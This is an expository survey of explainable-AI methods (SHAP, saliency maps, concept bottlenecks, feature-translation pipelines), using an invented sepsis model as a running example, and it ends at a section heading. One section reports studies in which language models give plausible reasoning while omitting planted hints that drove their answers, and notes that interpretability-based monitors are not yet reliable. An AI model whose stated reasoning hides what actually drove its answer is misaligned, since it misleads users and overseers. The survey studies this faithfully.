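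A clinician who sees 0.25 and 0.25 would wrongly conclude that the model relies on both facts equally. This mistake would matter if a patient got antibiotics as a precaution, without a confirmed infection. The clinician would expect a score somewhere in the middle, but the model would return 0. The even split does correctly describe the records, where the two facts are equally good signs of infection.

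Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent filling is the right rule for explaining a model, and they warn against "improving" SHAP by computing the conditional version more exactly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on what the explanation is for. They trained a model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without using body mass index as an input. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs the model used.

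Independent filling was clearly more useful for guiding loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default. But in a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditioning identified more of those 40 genes than independent filling did.

So the even split isn't a miscalculation. It becomes a model-to-explainer gap when somebody puts it under the heading "why the alarm went off".

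Independent filling runs the model on combinations that never occur in the records, such as a confirmed infection without antibiotics, and the model's output for these may be arbitrary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites a demonstration by Slack and colleagues that a dishonest developer can exploit this to make the LIME and SHAP charts of a biased model look harmless.

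Another option is to give correlated inputs one joint attribution. In the example, the pair gets 0.5 under either rule. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual inputs fail even for very simple functions once a single group of inputs is correlated, and argues for grouped attributions instead. With a joint attribution, the clinician would no longer be misled about antibiotics, but she wouldn't learn which of the two facts the model uses.

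### Maps that ignore the model, and attributions no better than a guess

An early and more basic worry about saliency maps was whether they depended on the trained model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the learned weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that describes what the network learned should degrade as the weights are replaced. Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map throughout. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

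A second test used networks that could only memorise their training data, because the labels had been shuffled. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests.

Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank image to the real one, was harder to judge. In the map for one test photograph of a bird, randomising the model's layers almost immediately scrambled the signs of the attributions, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it. But the bird's outline stayed visible after several layers were randomised, so a radiologist inspecting such a map by eye would have noticed nothing wrong.

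*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the task. If a photograph contains one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. Guided backpropagation passed the check on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't justify judging a map by whether it looks sensible, which is the practice Adebayo and colleagues were criticizing.

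*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof about a whole family of methods, rather than tests of particular ones. The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

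If a model uses only lactate, and its output is 0.34 for the patient and 0.06 on average, completeness requires lactate's attribution to be 0.28, whether the risk curve at 3.1 is rising, level or falling. If the output equalled the average, lactate's attribution would be zero, even on the steepest part of the curve. The doctor therefore can't learn from attributions what would happen if the lactate changed, although many people read them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trials paper that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on overall survival.

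The theorem applies to a reader who uses attributions alone to test which of two behaviours a model has, such as "risk rises with lactate" or "risk falls with lactate". For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the sensitivity and specificity she can guarantee add up to at most 1, no better than a coin toss.

A guarantee requires the test to succeed for every model in the class, including models that no training run would produce. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, on eight standard tabular and image datasets. A method can be both complete and linear, as SHAP is, although people sometimes cite the theorem as proof that none can. The recommended alternative is to decide exactly what you want to know, then change the input and run the model again.

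### When charts disagree or change

Data scientists mostly encounter this problem when explanation methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. The interviewees didn't mind different numbers, but they did mind different top features, different orderings and opposite signs, as when one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for a loan denial and another counted it as a reason against.

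Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that scored criminal defendants on seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When about two dozen practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

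Two conflicting charts can both be faithful to the model. In the worked example, one chart shows 0.5 and 0 and the other shows 0.25 and 0.25, and both are correct because they answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general rule that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same definition of a missing input, the same baseline and the same way of altering the case. It argues that most published comparisons fail that condition. The rule is sound, but it is little help to a doctor who has one chart and no record of which definition it used.

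The other common complaint is that the chart changes when nothing else seems to have changed. The explainer causes only some of these changes, so work from 2025 and 2026 is most useful for distinguishing the causes.

Random sampling is one reason an explanation method can misrepresent the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit-scoring case in which running approximate SHAP twice on the same applicant and model gives two different sets of important features. This instability comes from the explainer, and using more samples reduces it.

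Data preparation can also cause an explanation to misrepresent the model. Patel trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, froze it, and then grouped people's ages into bins before passing them to the model. With three bins of equal width, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time and compared the changes in the explanations with how much each method's results varied when it was rerun on the same inputs.

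The SHAP value for age changed by more than this noise under all six binning schemes. Depending on the scheme, it changed by a large amount for between 45 and 94 per cent of people, although their predicted class stayed the same. The LIME value changed by more than its noise in only two schemes, partly because LIME was much noisier to begin with. The ranking of the features hardly changed with either method. As Patel points out, the frozen model was in effect receiving a different age, so SHAP may have described the new situation accurately. But a bank clerk comparing two charts would see only that age had become more or less important.

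The last cause is retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads retrained models with the same procedure from different random starting points, and the importance ranking of some features was unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They also give a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, stay stable under retraining and rank every pair of inputs. Two interchangeable inputs are equally likely to be ranked in either order. The paper proposes averaging SHAP values over about 25 trained models and reporting ties where the order is arbitrary.

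*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows a mild version of this problem, using a credit-score formula whose true weights are known. Five types of model learned the formula with low error. Credit utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies in the formula, but SHAP ranked them the other way round for two of the models.

In both papers, SHAP may be entirely faithful to each model. The models themselves differ, and equally accurate models can make similar predictions while relying on different inputs. If the sepsis model's top-ranked input changes from heart rate to breathing rate after its yearly retraining, the doctors will probably think the chart is wrong. It would be more accurate to conclude that both rankings described the model rather than sepsis itself.

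A good result for one explanation method does not carry over to another, either. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) criticises researchers for measuring stability with a single technique and then calling the model's explanations stable in general.

### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can explain its own answers, either by writing out reasoning before the answer or on request afterwards. It produces this explanation like any other text, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

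Researchers can test whether a model's explanation matches the cause of its answer by planting a cause themselves. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) did this with multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the model first saw worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 tasks. The models gave plausible arguments for the wrong option and almost never mentioned the cue.

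*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. When a planted hint had changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks it usually did, so the reasoning contributed to the answer, but on others the answer mostly stayed the same.

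All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a quiz with hints isn't a medical consultation, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The test is easy to reuse, though. A hospital could add a senior colleague's guess to a set of patient notes, see whether the model's diagnosis moves towards it, and then check whether the model's stated reasons mention the guess.

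Another approach translates the network's internal activity into text instead of relying on the model's own account. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translation into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The translated text can be fluent and still be wrong about the network, just as a bar chart can be wrong. The same is true of text from a language model that only rewords SHAP's numbers.

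### Checking the explanation before an expert sees it

Developers can catch some of these failures without taking up doctors' time. They can run the explainer several times on the same patient, randomise the model and check whether the explanation changes, or try the explainer on an artificial model whose workings they know. They can also test a particular claim, such as a chart showing that the invented patient's normal temperature lowers her risk. A developer can raise the temperature from 37.0 to 38.5, keep her breathing rate at 24, and run the model again. If the risk falls, nobody should take the chart to mean that her normal temperature is reassuring.

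Few people seem to check faithfulness consistently. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Nearly a quarter either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44 per cent said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented. Of 617 papers from major machine learning conferences, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but a language model counted these claims, and nobody assessed the quality of the evaluations.

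Even careful checks of an explanation have limits. Krishna and colleagues point out that for a real model there is usually no list of true importances to compare the explanation with. The available scores also measure different things. In Patel's experiment, the score for how well LIME's weighted sum fitted the model stayed almost constant while the attributions changed, so the safeguard that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed would not have detected the change. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* mentions a toolkit with more than 35 measures of explanation quality, whose results depend heavily on the measure and its settings.

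Intervening on the model is the most convincing check, but it too can miss effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate parts, and compared SHAP's ranking with the effect of deleting each feature. Most apparent matches disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons. But deleting a feature can spread its activity over many others, each changing too little to detect, so a deletion with no visible effect doesn't prove that the feature was unused.

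### Removing the separate explainer

Rudin (2019) argued for a more radical remedy, using readable models in place of explained ones, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person affected by a medical or legal decision may be one of them. Afroogh and colleagues use the same reasoning in their definition of explainable AI, in which the explanatory model is either unfaithful to the original or of unknown faithfulness, because otherwise the original would not be a black box.

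Rudin also claims that people give up less accuracy than they think by using a readable model, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements rather than pixels. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard medical case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

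Pneumonia patients with asthma really did survive more often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals treated them quickly and aggressively, often in intensive care. Sending them home because of this pattern would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

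Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA2M, whose curves and heat maps people can read directly. It was about as accurate as models that are much harder to read. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but this time anyone could see it, along with a sudden rise in risk at age 86 and a drop after 100. These age effects may reflect how hard doctors try with patients of different ages. A doctor could set the asthma term to zero, or the team could add the missing information, such as whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and retrain the model.

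Readability therefore exposed the mistake but didn't prevent it. Accuracy figures could not have exposed it, because the patients in the test data had received the same special care. A SHAP chart of the neural network might well have shown asthma lowering the risk, but the team would have had to wonder whether the chart was right, and the network would have had no asthma term to correct.

Readable models aren't always available. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer them where feasible but accept that nobody knows how to build a readable language model. The same applies to much work with images and sound. A hospital that wants a model to read free-text notes has to rely on an explainer or do without an explanation.

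The argument that explanations must be wrong also rests on a weak assumption, that an explanation is meant to reproduce the whole model. The statement "With a lactate of 2.2 instead of 3.1, this patient's risk would have been 0.27" is exactly true of the invented sepsis model and far simpler than the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues require an explanation to be verifiably consistent with the model or with the specific behaviour it targets, and a limited explanation can meet that standard. They add that a faithful explanation may still be too coarse to be useful, so it should also have the other properties its use requires, such as completeness or robustness. Rudin's objection is still strong against charts presented as giving *the* reasons for a decision.

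Size is a problem even for readable models. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and the number of possible pairwise terms grows with the square of the number of inputs. No doctor will look through every term for each patient, so somebody has to pick the ones that matter most for that patient. This selection is itself a small explainer, but it is much easier to check than LIME because it picks from the model's real terms.

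Li also rejects the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations of the data, a second makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions when the two don't fit. The system predicted customer departures, patient survival and clicks on live-streaming videos more accurately than standard methods. However, Li uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the true relationships in the data. In the asthma case, an explanation could be highly faithful in this sense and still support sending the patients home.

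Setting the asthma term to zero may not fully repair the pneumonia model. If the records also list inhalers, the model still applies whatever it has learned about inhalers, which asthma patients use.

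## What if the explanation is accurate but not in the expert's terms?

Even if the developers have checked that the sepsis chart describes the model correctly, the doctor may get nothing from it. The data scientists may have transformed the inputs so heavily that she no longer recognises them. The explanation may show which part of the input affected the prediction, but not what in that part mattered. Or it may answer a question she didn't have. These are all vocabulary gaps, but they need different fixes. Better labels make inputs recognisable, for example, but they don't help if the explanation answers the wrong question.

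### Inputs that experts don't recognise

In one Colorado county, a team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on a typical report of possible child abuse or neglect before deciding whether to investigate. A model gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The model is a weighted sum with 461 possible inputs, a type researchers usually call interpretable.

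In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors to add explanations to this score. The main display used SHAP to list how much each input raised or lowered the score. Most of the screeners' confusion came from the inputs, not from the model or the explanation method. For example, a line might read "role of child is sibling: FALSE". Age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no inputs, one for each age band, so the display could show a large contribution from the band and almost none from the age itself.

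The team changed the display but not the model. They merged the age inputs into one line and added up their contributions. They reworded false statements as true ones, so "child has siblings: FALSE" became "child does not have siblings". They showed ten inputs by default and labeled them "risk factors" and "protective factors", because a "positive" contribution to a child's risk sounds like good news.

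Several of these changes came out of a trial in which 13 screeners worked through case reports with simulated data. They rated the list of contributions helpful in 91.8 per cent of 73 case analyses, but they saw the version before those changes, so the figure doesn't show that the rewording helped. The simulated cases had no real outcomes, so the trial could not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

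Rewording can't fix every explanation. The display showed that two parents' missing dates of birth considerably lowered a child's predicted risk, "which I can't imagine is protective", one screener said. The screener understood the words but could not see how the missing dates related to abuse.

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on this project and others in online education, cybersecurity, heart surgery and satellite monitoring. They argue that a model is only as interpretable as its features, and that researchers use the phrase "interpretable feature" too loosely. They found any definition in only 30 of the 106 papers they reviewed that used the phrase or an equivalent. Their taxonomy replaces the phrase with several properties that an expert may need.

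| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The expert can tell what the label refers to | "Age", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural in the expert's field | "Gender: male", not "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity that the expert can reason about | Horsepower, not normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | The expert has reason to think it is related to the outcome | For a car's top speed, horsepower but not colour |
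| Abstract concept | It combines several measurements into an idea that the field uses | "Participation", from hours of video watched and homework attempted |
| Trackable | The expert can trace it to the raw data | An average heart rate shown beside the original trace |
| Simulatable | The expert could recalculate it | "Total miles travelled per year", not "yearly miles travelled", which might be an average |

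The taxonomy also includes properties that matter to developers, such as whether a feature predicts the outcome and whether the model can accept it. These can conflict with the expert's needs. For example, normalised horsepower may suit a model, but few drivers would know whether a value of 0.8 is high.

Experts in different fields also prefer different features, and the features they find interpretable are not always simple. Course instructors preferred broad ideas such as participation. Security analysts looking for infected computers preferred the raw network logs to any summary, because the logs listed the suspicious web domains they had to investigate.

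### Converting features back before display

Data scientists transform inputs because many models accept only numbers, and some learn better when every input is on the same scale. According to *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine learning researchers involve experts, experts take part in this work less often than in other parts of development. Conversion into the experts' terms therefore tends to come afterwards, if at all.

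*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automatically converts explanations back into the expert's terms. Developers list the transformations the model needs, and the software stores a way to reverse each one's effect on an explanation. It transforms the patient's data, runs the explainer, and then converts the explanation back. Reversing a change of scale alters the displayed value but not its contribution. To reverse a split into yes-or-no columns, the software adds the columns' contributions together.

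The table below applies this to the invented sepsis patient, with more invented numbers. Suppose a version of the model receives lactate as three yes-or-no columns and every other input as its distance from the average patient, in standard deviations.

| What the model receives | SHAP contribution | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| lac_under2 = 0; lac_2to4 = 1; lac_over4 = 0 | +0.09; +0.05; −0.02 | Lactate 3.1 mmol/L (sample five hours old): raises risk by 0.12 |
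| sbp_z = −1.40 | +0.08 | Systolic blood pressure 96 mmHg: raises risk by 0.08 |
| hr_z = 2.00 | +0.05 | Heart rate 118 a minute: raises risk by 0.05 |
| rr_z = 1.50 | +0.04 | Breathing rate 24 a minute: raises risk by 0.04 |
| temp_z = −0.25 | −0.01 | Temperature 37.0 °C: lowers risk by 0.01 |

If the average systolic pressure is 124 and the standard deviation is 20, the software recovers the reading as 124 − 1.40 × 20 = 96. It can't recover the lactate value of 3.1 from the lactate columns, which show only that the value lies between 2 and 4, so it has to keep the original number. It also has to get the age of the blood sample from the laboratory record. The contributions still add up to 0.28, which raises the average risk of 0.06 to the patient's 0.34.

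The totals can match even when individual contributions are wrong. If SHAP treats the three lactate columns as separate inputs, it may run the model on an impossible patient whose lactate is in two bands at once. The sum of the three contributions can then differ from the contribution SHAP would give lactate as a single input. Pyreal can avoid this by running the explainer on the single category and splitting it into columns only when the model makes a prediction. Zytek and colleagues leave a formal check of converted explanations to future work.

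In a test of the converted charts, 94 people rated explanations of house-price and student-performance models for usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5. People with little data experience and no real-estate background gave the converted charts 3.06 and the raw ones 2.40. People with more data experience but no real-estate background rated the raw charts higher, at 3.01 against 2.73. For the 30 participants who had worked in real estate, conversion raised the rating of the house-price charts only from 2.72 to 2.88.

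The comments help to explain that small gain. Of 19 real-estate workers who commented on the raw charts, 13 didn't understand a feature or its value, and one wondered whether −0.62 bedrooms meant less than one room. Five of the ten who commented on the converted charts were still confused, and three of those five apparently thought each prediction was for a single house rather than a whole block. Conversion had fixed the units, but the model was still making predictions for blocks, which people in real estate don't normally price.

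Converting an explanation into the expert's terms can also hide what a model uses. In the 2022 taxonomy paper, Zytek and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts reoffending and gives Black defendants a higher risk. A malicious developer could include race in a broad "socioeconomic factors" line, so that the display no longer shows that the model uses it. This can also happen by accident, since contributions of +0.10 and −0.10 add up to zero.

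### From where the model looked to what it found

Conversion works when the inputs began as things experts can name, but an image model's inputs are pixels. A saliency map can faithfully highlight a breast lesion without showing whether the model responded to its irregular edge, its density or its size. A radiologist would give each of those findings a different weight.

Concept activation vectors test whether a named concept affects a trained network's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). Suppose a radiologist wants to know whether a network uses irregular edges when it labels a lesion malignant. She collects images that show irregular edges, and the developers add a random set for comparison. They run both sets through the network and record the activity of one layer, which gives a list of numbers for each image.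 They then treat each list as a point in space and train a simple classifier to find a flat boundary between the two sets. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the images with irregular edges.

The developers then take images that belong to the malignant class and calculate how the malignancy score would respond if the layer's activity moved slightly in that direction:

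$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr) \cdot v_C$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into a score. If $S_C(x)$ is positive for 90 per cent of the malignant images, then moving the activity slightly towards "irregular edge" raises the score for those images. Any two sets of images define some direction, so the developers repeat the procedure with many random sets and check that the real concept gives a clearly different result.

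Kim and colleagues applied this to a network that graded diabetic eye disease. To recognise the mildest grade, the network relied on a concept that combined haemorrhages with tiny aneurysms. Tiny aneurysms alone are the normal sign of that grade, but haemorrhages point to the next grade up. The network often graded mild cases too severely, and the doctor they consulted wanted to reduce the weight it gave the combined concept for the mildest grade.

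The method can't do that because it only measures. The vector also captures any difference between the two sets of images, so if most of the images with irregular edges came from one hospital's scanner, it may partly represent the scanner.

### Concept bottleneck models and their leaks

A concept bottleneck model builds the concepts into the prediction, so that an expert can change them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues popularised the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, write it as a chain:

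$$x \;\rightarrow\; z = g(x) \;\rightarrow\; c = h(z) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{y} = f(c)$$

A network $g$ turns the image or record $x$ into an internal representation $z$. A second part, $h$, turns $z$ into scores $c$ for named concepts. The last part, $f$, predicts the outcome from those scores alone and is usually simple, often a weighted sum. In the standard version, experts label the concepts in the training data, which is expensive. Newer versions take the concepts from a pretrained vision-language model or find patterns first and name them later.

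Suppose that a bottleneck version of the invented sepsis model gives the patient 0.80 for poor circulation, 0.50 for likely infection and 0.35 for breathing difficulty. Its final step is

$$\text{risk} = 0.02 + 0.20 \times \text{circulation} + 0.25 \times \text{infection} + 0.10 \times \text{breathing}$$

which gives 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.125 + 0.035 = 0.34. The doctor examines the patient and finds her circulation normal. She knows about the seizure, which would account for the lactate, so she sets poor circulation to 0. The risk falls to 0.18, below the alarm threshold of 0.30. Nobody had to retrain anything, although the correction applies only to this patient. The radiologist who found an opacification that the Covid system had missed could have used the same kind of control.

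Researchers usually test expert correction under favorable conditions. Alshami and colleagues point out that many experiments replace every predicted concept with its true label, as if an expert had checked them all and made no mistakes. A doctor on a busy ward might correct only one score out of twenty, and might get it wrong.

How much accuracy bottleneck models lose depends on the task. Koh and colleagues found no loss when the models graded arthritis in knee X-rays. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network misclassified about 18 per cent, and the bottleneck models 20 to 24 per cent.

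Developers can often recover lost accuracy by letting the concepts encode information beyond what their names describe. A "hard" bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept, while a "soft" one passes on a score, such as 0.80, that can include extra information. Suppose two patients both have poor circulation, one with a score of 0.81 and the other with 0.87. If higher scores tend to occur with a feature of the record that predicts sepsis but is unrelated to circulation, the final step can learn to use the difference. The doctor sees "poor circulation" in both cases and doesn't know that the score also reflects something else.

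This is leakage. A measure that Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025 compares each predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ with its true label $c_i$:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is the information a concept gives about the outcome $y$, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about $y$. A score above zero means the predicted concept reveals more about the outcome than the real concept could.

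Alshami and colleagues applied this measure and several others to five supervised designs, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. Soft concepts leaked more than hard ones, but hard bottlenecks were often less accurate and more difficult to train. Developers could reduce leakage by making the concept predictions more accurate. Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of the evidence for a concept lay in the part of the image that showed it. The results were consistently weak, even when the predictions were accurate, so a model might report a bird's beak colour correctly because it recognised the wing.

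*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a cruder test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they contain no information about the images or their classes, and then retrains the model. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing, which is 10 per cent accuracy on a dataset with ten classes. A well-known design that needs no concept labels leaked a lot of class information, because its final step predicted the class from the continuous concept scores.

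A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs, from one training run each. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing because they don't determine the prediction, which is a worse fault in an explanation than leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such routes around the bottleneck as leakage too.

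Leakage also undermines correction. If the invented model's "likely infection" score contains some information about lactate, setting poor circulation to 0 removes only part of lactate's influence. The risk might stay above 0.30, and the doctor would probably conclude that infection was keeping it there. I would trust a concept bottleneck more when its concepts are yes-or-no findings that radiologists already record than when they are soft scores that nobody has tested.

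### An answer to the wrong question

Even an explanation in flawless medical language can fail to answer the doctor's question. Suppose she suspects that the alarm depends on the five-hour-old lactate result. She asks herself, "Why did it go off?" and opens the SHAP chart, which shows why the patient's risk differs from the average. To test her suspicion, she needs a counterfactual that shows whether the alarm would still sound if the lactate were lower.

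Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, call this the selection problem. A user has to turn a doubt into a query and then turn the query into a choice of technique. They describe the doubt as $\omega = (x, y, \phi)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the model's output and $\phi$ is the gap in the user's understanding, including why she wants to fill it. Of all the available techniques $E$, only a subset $E^*(\omega)$ would resolve that doubt. The selection problem occurs when the chosen technique $\hat{e}$ falls outside the subset:

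$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega)$$

Two people can ask the same question and need different answers, depending on why they are asking. A rejected loan applicant who asks "Why?" may want to know which one or two changes would get her approved. A trainee loan officer who asks the same question may want to know how the model treats applicants in general.

The software cannot detect the mistake. It receives a request for a SHAP chart and displays a correct one, so its records look the same whether or not the chart helped. Having developers choose the technique in advance doesn't help either, because although they know what each method does, they don't know what question the doctor will have.

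The weakest premise is that users can't reliably match questions to techniques. Vlases and Morrison support it with indirect evidence, such as a published question bank that does the matching for designers, and they call for studies to test it. The child-welfare project gives it modest support. In interviews, screeners said they were interested in "what if" explanations, but in the trial they rated the what-if display helpful in only 16.4 per cent of case analyses. They also rejected a display of similar past cases, because their profession discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another.

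Vlases and Morrison propose having a language model take a question in ordinary words and pass it to the right explainer. They sketch a version for medical imaging with four techniques, but report no results from users. The doctor would not have to choose a technique, but she would still have to describe her doubt, and the language model would have only that description to work from. It could ask follow-up questions, which is probably the best argument for the design.

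Sometimes no explanation technique can answer the expert's question. The doctor may want to know whether infection or the seizure explains the lactate. That question is about the patient, so explaining the model's reasoning can't settle it. A system that always returns an explanation will answer a different question, so it needs to be able to report that none of its methods apply.

### Three pipelines that translate

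The published pipelines translate into the expert's terms at different points: before training, when the user asks a question, or after the explainer has run. People can also do the translating, but that is part of how builders and experts work together.

In *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025), experts start restructuring the data before the model is trained, so its explanations don't have to be converted back into their terms. They use interactive charts to choose the unit of analysis, add its context, summarise what happens within it, and revise these choices after seeing the model's errors.

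In one case study, the raw data were daily Covid-19 cases and population movements in 52 Spanish provinces over 64 weeks. The team smoothed the daily figures, divided them into weeks and gave each week one of four levels for cases and for mobility. Weeks at the same level became a single event. The model predicted each event's severity from the levels in the six weeks before it. The team chose six weeks because changes in movement take about three weeks to affect case numbers, and the trend takes another three to become visible. An epidemiologist can discuss "low mobility three weeks earlier" much more easily than a column of daily counts.

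The explanations are rules produced by a method called LORE. LORE runs the model on altered copies of a case, as LIME does, and then fits a small decision tree to the results. Cappuccio and colleagues restricted the copies to plausible ones. For Covid-19, they used the real data to work out how likely each level is to follow another, so that a province in the copies rarely jumps from the lowest level to the highest in a week. In a second study, on fishing boats, they discarded any copy whose minimum speed was higher than its median.

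They compared the altered copies with those produced by standard methods for realism, closeness to the original case and diversity, and found that expert knowledge improved the copies' quality. These criteria don't measure whether an expert understands the rules better. The boat model reached 98 per cent accuracy at recognising six kinds of movement, so restructuring the data doesn't have to make a model inaccurate. But its three-hour segments overlapped by two hours, so the figure may be too high if neighbouring segments ended up in both the training and the test data.

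*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that starts from the user's question. It is built around an ontology, a formal catalogue that records which type of explanation suits which question and which explainer can produce it. A language model turns a question, such as why diabetes is more likely in a woman of 60 whose BMI is 28, into a logical expression and a type of explanation. The system then looks up a suitable explainer and runs it. For a contrastive explanation, which addresses why the model gave one output and not another, it uses SHAP. Finally, a language model writes up the result, following a template for that type of explanation.

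Chari and colleagues tested each stage separately on a diabetes dataset of 768 women, which shows where the pipeline fails. The first stage chose the right type of explanation for 27 of 53 test questions. It got all three counterfactual questions right, but none of the five contrastive ones and only one of the 14 that called for similar cases. Doctors often ask contrastive questions, such as "Why sepsis and not the after-effects of a seizure?" The language model was Llama 3, and a current one would probably do better.

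The SHAP output scored 0.71 for faithfulness. The final text scored only 25 per cent on a different measure, which estimates how much of the text the explainer's output supports. The abstract's figure of 70 per cent faithfulness refers to the explainer, but a reader could easily mistake it for a score for the text users see.

In the paper's worked example, the question is why the model predicts diabetes for a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18, although the dataset contains only women. The generated answer gives two rules "based on the features 'Age' and 'BMI'", but neither rule uses age. One rule classifies anyone with a BMI up to 32.25 as not having diabetes, which would include this man. The answer nevertheless recommends the rules as a clear guideline.

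Twenty students and researchers who work with AI, none of them clinicians, rated the system. More than 90 per cent responded positively to most types of explanation, but Chari and colleagues counted "neutral" as positive. Even counted that way, only a third were confident that the system works well, and only a third liked using it for decisions.

### When the translation adds something

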